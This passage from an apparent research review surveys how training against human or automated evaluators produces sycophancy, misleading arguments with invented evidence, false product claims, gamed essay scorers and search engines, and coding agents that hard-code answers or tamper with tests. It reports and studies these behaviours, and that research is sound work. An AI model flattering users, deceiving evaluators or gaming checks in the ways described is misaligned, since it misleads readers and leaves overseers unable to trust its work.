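The model typically returned to a more normal style shortly before using a tool or replying to a person. The finished model's reasoning is also denser than that of earlier Claude models, with more jargon and clipped phrasing, but Anthropic says nearly illegible passages are rare. The system card doesn't give a cause for the change, so the card puzzle can't serve as evidence that a length penalty was responsible.

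Dense reasoning may also affect the replies, since the same network writes both. Some people who tried Fable 5 before its release complained that its writing was dense and hard to follow in places, and that it explained less of its ongoing work. It was also one of the nine large models whose replies contained more rare word pairs than human writing. But neither finding shows that the reasoning made the replies dense, and the same training could have made both the reasoning and the replies dense.

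Kirchner and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for readable reasoning could reduce its accuracy and teach it to hide its intentions. They suggest leaving the reasoning alone and training a second model to write the explanation, an approach Kim and Lee later tried. The explanation would be easier to check, but it might not describe how the first model reached its answer.

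## Answers that convince or flatter readers without being right

Contractors made more mistakes checking maths solutions when the text was hard to follow. People also misjudge clear text if it argues well for a false answer or agrees with what they already think. A reward model trained on people's choices learns these weaknesses along with their good judgement. A policy can then raise its score by producing answers that seem right more often, even if its accuracy doesn't improve.

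### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how raters' preferences can cause it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training a reward model on people's choices and then optimising a policy against that model.

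Suppose a user states a false belief, which the original model endorses in 20% of its answers and corrects in the rest. Suppose also that raters prefer an endorsement to a correction 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, endorsements then score ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, higher. If nothing else about the answers affects the reward, the ideal policy multiplies the original odds of an endorsement by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. The share of endorsements rises from 20% to 65% with β = 0.1, and to 97% with β = 0.04.

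Real answers differ in many ways besides whether they endorse the belief. In general, endorsements become more common exactly when they correlate positively with e^(r/β) among the original model's answers, where r is the reward. The exponential gives most weight to the highest scores, so a few very high-scoring endorsements can be enough to cause this increase, even if corrections score better on average. Best-of-n selection works similarly. But a model that always corrects the belief has no endorsements to reinforce. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common, and the gaps predicted which way a model's behaviour would shift.

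### Wrong answers that evaluators accepted

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training makes people worse at spotting errors, using two tasks with known answers. For questions from the QuALITY dataset, the model chose between two answers about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. For problems from the APPS benchmark, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem, 34 on average.

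They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the questions with two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For programming, they trained a model from DeepSeek and rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests, to imitate the people in a pilot study, who had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

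Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers. They could consult the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an output came from the original model or the trained one, and they were paid more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
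|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. The paper's abstract says false positives (wrong outputs that people accepted) rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. These are percentage points, and both relative increases are about 60%. Evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the trained models' outputs. They used the full three minutes on questions from both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

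The original question-answering model also made up evidence, but some of it was irrelevant, and its arguments sometimes switched sides halfway through. The trained model argued consistently and made up better evidence. To defend a wrong answer about open-access publishing, it invented a quotation full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

The trained programming model wrote fewer separate functions and more tangled code, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clearer structure made the error easier to find.

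Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate and misled evaluators much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the problem.

### A dispute over missing text

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, examined the original paper's code and concluded that bugs may explain much of its result. On QuALITY, neither reward model received the passage during policy training, so they could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones and could only reward arguments that sounded plausible. Chandna et al. say the original paper never mentions this, although an appendix table does list the task-specific reward model's inputs without the passage.

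The policy saw only the first few hundred tokens of each passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and in about 87% of cases the shortened version didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The policy therefore had little chance of raising its reward by finding the right answer. When the reviewers repeated the training, the resulting policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

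They then corrected one of the three experiments, which used QuALITY and the general reward model. They gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt. The policy's accuracy rose above 70%, compared with about 50%, the level of guessing, in the original experiment.

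The missing text was only part of the cause. When the reviewers shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Either the newer model or the new prompts must have made a difference, and the reviewers didn't test which.

Chandna and colleagues didn't have people judge the corrected model's answers, so we don't know how convincing its remaining errors were. They also didn't rerun the other two experiments. In the programming experiment, a length limit cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on the output may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. They agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings.

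The original researchers stand by their conclusion. They replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check long articles either. They added that popular training software often truncates text, and that they never asked for or rewarded deception.

Their point about time is reasonable. At 250 words a minute, an evaluator with three minutes could read only about a fifth of a typical QuALITY passage. But a developer who wanted correct answers would not hide most of the passage from the policy as well. The human measurements still show that people accepted more wrong outputs from these particular models, but are weak evidence that well-built training has the same effect on questions like QuALITY's. The programming result is stronger, though it needs to be repeated without the length limits.

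### A sales assistant that had the facts

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to play a shopping assistant that had the information it needed, a table of each product's features. A larger Llama model played the customer, who could see at most the prices and wanted, for example, a television with 8K resolution. The customer talked to the assistant, chose one of three products or none, and gave feedback before finding out whether the product was suitable.

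The researchers also scored each customer's actual outcome. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. As training continued, satisfaction rose but the average score fell below zero, so customers would on average have done better by buying nothing.

A later paper from the same group, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), measured how this training changed what a Llama model told customers about the cheapest product. When the table showed that the product lacked the requested feature, the share of answers claiming it had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the table didn't specify the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate what the model treated as true, and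 concluded that it had stopped reporting the facts reliably, mostly without becoming confused about them.

In *RLHS*, training on feedback that simulated customers gave after learning the outcome produced a more honest assistant, which supports the idea that early ratings were the problem. Real people in an online study also made better purchases with that assistant and were more satisfied with it. As on QuALITY, the problem arose because the evaluator didn't have access to the relevant facts. The policy did have access to them this time, so only the reward prevented it from learning to give truthful answers.

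### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User ratings seem to have had a similar effect in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind the chatbot, which 500 million people were using each week. In its first account of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

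A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explained the training. The company scores answers with several reward signals during reinforcement learning, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including ones involving ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and newer training data, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

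OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the ratings. It also did not explain how it turned ratings into a reward. No user has rated the answers a model writes during training, so OpenAI presumably trained another model to predict users' ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the favourable test and trial results and released it. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would probably do well in it.

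According to OpenAI, the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that such behaviour could affect users' mental health and make them emotionally over-reliant on the chatbot. In its first account, it also said that sycophantic conversations can cause distress. OpenAI did not estimate in either account how many people the update harmed.

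By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### What flattering answers do to judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models requests for personal advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models told the writer they were not in the wrong 51% of the time on average.

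The researchers then had 800 people each recall a real conflict of their own, similar to one of four examples, and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other was designed not to. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was about half a point lower. They also rated the answers as 9% better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

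A developer who trained on those ratings would have rewarded the version that made people more sure of themselves. But the experiment recorded whether people intended to apologise, not whether they did. It also had no group that decided without a chatbot, so the difference could come partly from the other version talking people out of their views.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included such a group and reached a more reassuring result. They gave each of 1,500 people ten tasks from a set of 30, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

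The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, but it still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than when they decided alone. It also improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that AI advice would push people further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot brought choices together less, but it didn't push them significantly further apart than when people decided alone.

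Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. This can be consistent with Cheng and colleagues' ratings, because Cheng and colleagues compared the usual amount of flattery with much less, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with more. People may like roughly as much flattery as current models provide. The studies also covered different topics, and people may want information when deciding how to invest but support when describing a quarrel.

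A chatbot can also mislead people without telling them anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to work out a hidden rule, that the numbers were even. Of those who saw random examples that fit the rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the rate among people who used an unmodified GPT chatbot. The unmodified chatbot had much the same effect as one told to give examples that confirmed people's guesses. Checking the examples for errors would not have revealed the problem, because the bias was in their selection. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research by Noshin and colleagues that found users unlikely to notice sycophancy.

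### Text trained to win over an audience

Companies and campaigns may care more about sales or votes than about ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to write product pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated the audiences by playing 20 characters with different biographies, who compared two texts, commented on them and chose one. The models learned to imitate the texts that most of the audience preferred and, in one version of the training, also to predict the audience's comments.

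GPT-4o then checked the texts against the original product description, biography or news article. The table shows results for the version with comments. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of comparisons with the original model. The last two columns show the share of texts that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresenting a product or spreading disinformation.

| Task | Model | Gain in success | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
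|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the article said at least 78. Such errors became more common in five of the six cases, but most of the texts had none that GPT-4o detected. The increase for Llama's sales pitches is too small to distinguish from noise, because GPT-4o's three checks of the original model's pitches gave error rates from 1.8% to 2.5%.

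The abstract reports relative increases, which sound larger. For example, its 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. It also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs, and the experiment involved no real purchases or votes.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. On average, training for approval again increased misrepresentation in sales pitches, but it did not increase disinformation in campaign statements.

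The gain in appeal carried over to real people in the one case tested. They preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the result with the simulated audience. The test didn't measure whether they believed any false claims.

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with models instructed to change their minds. The researchers trained a reward model on more than 56,000 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. A chatbot then generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score.

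Using a reward model to choose replies from two open Llama models moved people's opinions by an extra 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9. With commercial models the gain was less than one point, perhaps because their replies varied less and left the reward model little to choose from. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, but where training and prompting made the models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. The reward model predicted only changes of opinion, so a false claim that persuaded people could score as well as a true one.

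Optimising a model for persuasion doesn't always make it more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. A model trained to imitate persuasive arguments changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than an earlier version of the model. Further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added only 0.03, which was not significant. The pairs came from the same collection of arguments that the model had already learned to imitate, so the model may have had little left to learn from them.

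## Web pages, papers and applications written for automated readers

Website owners, students and job applicants also write for automated evaluators. They work out what a search or screening system selects and produce more of it, and readers get the texts it selects. Readers' opinions affect this process only if the system's operator measures them.

In his essay *Probabilistische Intuition*, the literary scholar Hannes Bajohr describes a blog post that he considers optimised for search traffic rather than information. The post is about a 1978 panel from the comic strip *Nancy* that became a minor meme in 2022. In the panel, a boy who seems to work in a fishing shop holds up a tin of bait and says "They pay me in woims", which is "worms" in a heavy Bronx accent. The post, which Bajohr thinks a language model wrote all or most of, never explains this. It suggests that "woims" could be a Reddit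 in-joke or a blend of "warm coins", and cites Umberto Eco on ambiguity. A reader who found the post by searching for the phrase would still not have understood the joke. Bajohr adds that the mistake dates from 2023 and that current models decode the word easily.

### Rewriting pages for AI search

A chatbot with web search turns a question into search queries, retrieves pages and writes an answer that cites some of them. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means rewriting a page so that these chatbots cite it or use more of its text.

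Wu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Experience to Skill*, automate this with a system called MAGEO:

1. A search service returns ten pages for a question. The researchers pick one at random as the target, and an AI engine answers the question from the ten originals.
2. One language-model agent draws up a profile of what the engine favours, such as tables or statistics.
3. A second agent plans changes to the target page, using the profile and a store of edits that worked before.
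4. A third agent writes several edited versions.
5. A fourth agent predicts how each version will score, rejects those that stray too far from the original meaning and keeps the best of the rest.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the score stops rising or the budget for edits runs out.
7. The engine answers again from the same ten pages, with the edited page in place of the original.

Only one page changes, so apart from chance variation, any difference between the two answers comes from the edits. The score is

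S = λV + (1 − λ)I − γ(1 − A).

V measures how much of the answer cites the page and how prominently. I measures how much the page influenced the answer and how faithful the text remained. A is the accuracy of the claims that the answer attributes to the page. Wu and colleagues set both λ and γ to 0.5.

The table compares MAGEO with methods that each make one kind of change, such as adding quotations. Visibility is based on the number of words in sentences that cite the page, and the original page scores 1. Judged importance is a model's estimate of how important the page would seem to a reader of the answer.

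| Engine | Visibility, best simple recipe | Visibility, MAGEO | Judged importance, original | Judged importance, MAGEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.33 | 4.52 | 7.37 | 7.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.29 | 5.30 | 7.33 | 8.17 |
| Qwen3 Max | 1.33 | 3.84 | 6.21 | 6.65 |

The page takes up several times as much of the answer, but its judged importance rises by less than one point.

In an example about ocean acidification and coral reefs, the first round of edits put the main words of the question into the title and reordered the text. The second added chemical details and references, the third rewrote the text for general readers, and the fourth removed alarming phrases and added bold subheadings. Most of these changes could also help human readers.

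Other drafts were worse. Many of those written for GPT-5.2 contained bracketed reference markers, sometimes without a real reference list, and some had invented references. The fourth agent should have rejected these drafts. The penalty for wrong attributions doesn't seem to work as intended either. When Wu and colleagues raised γ from 0.25 to 2, the share of false citations rose from 3.1% to 5.8%, when it should have fallen.

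Visibility peaked around the fifth version, and further edits could slightly reduce faithfulness. Wu and colleagues call this "over-optimization fatigue". It differs from the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured because here the score itself stopped rising.

The evidence for MAGEO is partly circular. The same score guided the edits and measured their success, and a language model supplied much of that score. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the benchmark's questions and was one of the engines under test. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, warns that circularity is greatest when the same model rewrites the page, writes the answer and scores it.

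Wu and colleagues had three people rate 100 answers, and these ratings correlated with the automatic score at 0.81. But the raters were language-processing specialists, and they judged how visible, influential and accurately cited a page was, not whether the new answers or the rewritten pages were more useful to read.

### What a gain in visibility is worth

Martinez reviewed 45 studies of GEO and related topics, with a cut-off in July 2026. The field's best-known figure, a gain of "up to 40%", comes from the paper by Aggarwal and colleagues that introduced GEO. They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for a question and edited one of them. Adding quotations raised that page's share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%, on a measure that gives more weight to earlier passages. This is a relative gain of 41% for a page that the model had already received, and it doesn't measure how many people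 would visit the page. People often repeat the figure as a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT, which the experiment didn't test.

The shares of the five pages add up to 100%, so one page can gain share only if others lose it. When the edit was to add citations, the fifth-placed page's share rose by 115% and the first-placed page's fell by 30%.

Outside such an experiment, a page has to get through three stages:

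P(cited) = P(engine searches) × P(page retrieved, given a search) × P(page cited, given retrieval).

Most GEO experiments measure only whether an engine cites a page it has already retrieved, so they miss any loss in retrieval. Suppose an engine always searches, retrieves a page for 20% of questions and cites it in 30% of those cases. The page then appears in 6% of answers. If a rewrite raises the citation rate to 36% but lowers the retrieval rate to 15%, the page appears in only 5.4%. SAGEO Arena, an experiment that included retrieval from 171,003 documents, found that rewriting the body text reduced pages' presence in the top 20 search results by about 9% and their final citations by about 6%.

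The gains also transfer poorly. In another benchmark, C-SEO Bench, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a significant improvement, and the gains shrank as more pages adopted the same method. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanity's Last Choice* that results from different benchmarks are hard to compare. Some methods are allowed to rewrite a whole page while others can only add a short passage, so a higher score can reflect more freedom to edit rather than a better method.

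Common advice to publishers seems to have little effect on how often live AI engines cite their pages. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days. In their main set of answers, about home internet, pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations than other pages, but heavily cited websites also use these blocks more often. Among pages of the same website, those with the block had 3.4% fewer citations, not a significant difference. Summary boxes, author details and structured data made no significant difference either.

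Pages got more citations if their title or one of their paragraphs closely matched a question in the study. An increase of one standard deviation in either kind of match was associated with about 14% to 16% more citations. A close match can help a reader who has that question if the page answers it correctly, but the measure of matching doesn't account for correctness.

Within websites, a page's measured features explained 2.8% of the variation in citations, while how often ChatGPT's own searches retrieved the page and how high they ranked it explained 32%. Those searches also changed constantly, and when Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT the same question twice on one day, the cited pages overlapped by only 15%. A publisher who edits a page and then sees ChatGPT cite it could easily credit the edit for a citation that happened by chance. Chen and Koudas used small models through the companies'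 programming interfaces, so the consumer products may behave differently.

### Accuracy, sourcing and readers

A citation from an AI search engine doesn't show that the cited page is correct, or that the engine has represented it fairly. Martinez cites a 2023 audit of four AI search engines in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. In a 2026 study of Google's AI summaries, about 11% of 98,020 claims lacked sufficient support. Another study tested 19,154 pages cited by AI search engines with a detector, which labelled about 16% of them AI-generated.

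None of these audits shows that GEO caused the problems. But GEO can plausibly reduce accuracy, because Aggarwal and colleagues' method rewarded added statistics and references without a strong check that they were true.

There is little evidence about how writing for automated readers affects human readers. Aggarwal and colleagues gave more weight to the beginning of an answer because they assumed, without testing it, that people pay more attention to it. One study of a single website measured visits. Referrals from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold after the owners optimised some pages, but visits to the other pages had already risen 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew. After adjusting for this growth, the researchers estimated that the changes multiplied visits by 1.82, but a further check could not rule out chance (p = 0.16). Visits also don't show whether people found what they needed.

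Hidden instructions and honest rewrites both reach a model through the text it reads. In an experiment Martinez describes, manipulative text raised AI systems' recommendation rate for a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. Some researchers have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, and conferences have responded by declaring this misconduct.

### Nonsense essays with high marks

Automated essay scorers had a similar problem before modern language models existed. They estimate an essay's quality from features that software can count. Perelman (2020) explains in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that he developed a program called BABEL to show that students could get a high score by putting such features into any essay, however incoherent.

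On his web page *BABEL Generator*, Perelman reports that the generator's gibberish consistently scored well on every system he tried. One was e-rater, software from the testing organisation ETS that provides one of the two scores for each essay in the Graduate Record Exam, a graduate admissions test. In an interview reported by Education Week (2014), he argued that software that rewards complete nonsense is "not grading human communication".

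In a demonstration two years earlier, essay-scoring software had agreed reasonably well with human graders. Both results can be true, because students trying to write a good essay rarely produce fluent nonsense. A test on ordinary essays therefore gives little information about how the software would score such nonsense. The Sudoku reward model of Pang and colleagues is a similar case.

ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor responded with a detector. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), they reported that it could flag BABEL's essays without harming a large set of essays written in good faith, but acknowledged that using BABEL was only one way to game the system. Perelman replied that they had solved a problem that didn't exist, since BABEL was a research tool. A student is more likely to pad a weak but coherent essay with impressive words, which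 a detector for BABEL's output might miss.

Expert readers could catch the nonsense essays, as a commentary from the National Education Policy Center points out. BABEL therefore showed that software and people clearly disagreed about the essays, but did not show whether students wrote worse because software was grading them.

### Applications that a model screens

Many job applicants now write with language models, and employers use similar models to screen the applications. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether models prefer their own writing, as some models that judge fiction seem to. They took 2,245 CVs written by people before such tools were common and had each model rewrite the summary at the top. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original.

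After Xu and colleagues adjusted for length, tone and other features of the text, the larger models favoured their own summaries over human-written ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. A gap of 82 points means a model would choose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced its gap from 82 points to 61.

Eighteen people also compared summaries without knowing who had written them. Even where these people preferred the human-written summary, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 consistently chose their own summaries. This is direct evidence that the models and human readers disagreed, but only three people judged each type of comparison, and Xu and colleagues found them online rather than among professional recruiters.

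In a hiring simulation, a model screened ten CVs for four interviews. Five had summaries written by humans, and five had summaries of the same candidates written by the screening model itself. The CVs with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to get an interview, depending on the occupation.

A real screening system would usually have more than a summary to assess, and many of the competing applicants would also have used AI. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), 11 models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the scoring models were given only the letters, the most and least favoured writing models were about one point apart on average. Adding the CVs reduced the top model's advantage over the average from 0.45 points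 to 0.12.

Small differences can still decide who gets through. In the worst case, the stronger candidates used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. On average, this pushed about 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half, in addition to the two or so who would have fallen out even if everyone had used the same model. The stronger candidates were those whose CVs the screening model had scored higher, and no recruiter assessed them.

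Letters that resembled the job advertisement more closely tended to score higher. A recruiter might see the resemblance as a sign of relevance or as just repetition. The letters were also hard to read, averaging between 6 and 21 on a standard readability formula where 100 means very easy. The screening models gave somewhat higher scores to letters that were easier to read, but they also rewarded longer words, which tend to make a letter harder to read. Pagan and colleagues did not test how people would respond to the resemblance or the difficulty.

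In a study of actual hiring cited by Pagan and colleagues, Galdin and Silbert used data from the jobs site Freelancer.com and found that widespread use of AI had made written applications much less informative about applicants. They estimated that employers hired high-ability workers 19% less often as a result. Replacing the screening model with a human reader would not solve this problem, because weak and strong applicants can now send equally polished letters.

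## How this compares with cheating on tests and other evaluator exploitation

The best-known reward hacking happens in programming, where a model can pass a task's tests without solving the task, for example by hard-coding the expected answers or editing the test file. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking in such tasks as satisfying the checks while violating the task's intent. Hacked prose fits the same definition, but the intent of a piece of writing is harder to define, which makes violations harder to identify.

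| | Cheating on coding tests | Hacked prose |
|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator sees | Test results, and sometimes the code | The text, sometimes with a rubric or a reference answer |
| Whether a correct answer exists | Usually, though the tests may check only part of it | For facts and calculations, but not for style |
| How people notice the exploit | Further tests fail, or logs show an edited file | Someone reads the text, or readers' ratings diverge from the scores |
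| Who bears the cost | Whoever relies on the software | Readers, who lose time or come to believe something false |

The line between the two is not sharp. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved tangled programs much as other people approve a well-argued false answer.

Efroni warns that people and judge models can both miss cheating, even in programming. Efroni therefore planted exploits in the tasks of Terminal Bench, a benchmark of terminal and coding work, so that a program can detect when a model uses one. Wang, Hao and colleagues did something similar for prose by giving a judge a hidden bias toward self-praise. Both methods show whether a model will exploit a known weakness, but neither would have uncovered the invented policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment, because nobody had anticipated them.

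User complaints are another source of evidence. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents, mostly from sites that programmers use. A language model labelled 328 of them as sycophancy, 217 as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. About a fifth of all the incidents are rated significant or severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and none of the published labels is specifically for empty or unreadable writing. Complaints probably undercount prose produced by reward hacking, because users are less likely to notice that a fluent answer is empty than that a file is missing.

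### Whether one kind leads to the other

A 2024 experiment found that exploitation could spread from conversation to code. The researchers built four training tasks that rewarded faults seen in real models, such as telling people what they already believed. In each of 15 rounds, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote five answers to every question, and the researchers trained it on the highest-scoring ones. The model then exploited the reward 2.6 times as often as before on four tasks it had not been trained on.

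The largest increase, 19 percentage points, came on a task much like cheating on tests. The model had to choose between a correct program that failed a faulty test and one that passed every test by hard-coding the answers. The smallest increase, one point, came on a task in which an email assistant could hide a complaint about its own past conduct. Training also led the model to reason more often about how someone would evaluate its answer. Such reasoning is useful in many tasks, which may be why the exploitation spread.

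The model is several generations old, and the tasks were easy multiple-choice questions. Its instructions mentioned that a "preference model" would not see its private reasoning, which may have prompted it to think about scoring. The programming task also said that the tests would decide the evaluation, so picking the hard-coded answers didn't clearly violate the instructions.

*School of Reward Hacks* (2025) included gamed writing among its training tasks and reported that exploitation spread to new tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) as evidence that rewarding a model for behaviour its developers did not intend can make it misbehave on unrelated prompts. One partial remedy is to tell the model during training that the exploit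 is acceptable, so that what the developers reward no longer conflicts with what they asked for. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic published further research in August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

Cheating can also spread without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those that had seen only an empty record. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still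 cheated.

The same could happen when a team of agents writes reports, because a draft that wins approval through a trick becomes an example for the others. But Vaid studied cheats that pass an automated check, and a trick of style might spread less easily, because an agent would first have to work out which feature of the draft won approval.

### Models that follow their graders

A model can learn to add headers because headers scored well, without any notion that a judge exists. Højmark and colleagues, who work at the research group Apollo Research and at OpenAI, use "reward-seeking" for something narrower. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't reveal this, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore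 changed the models' beliefs:

1. A language model writes thousands of memos, articles and other documents describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. For example, the grader might want double quotation marks and users single ones.
2. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
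3. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses double quotation marks.

If the first copy uses them at rate R₁ and the second at rate R₂, the grader's pull is

ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂)).

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The documents have to describe a grader whose preferences conflict with someone else's, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognised the set-up as a test and chose whatever they thought would look good.

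They applied the method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence on the model grew during training, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to any authority they read about.

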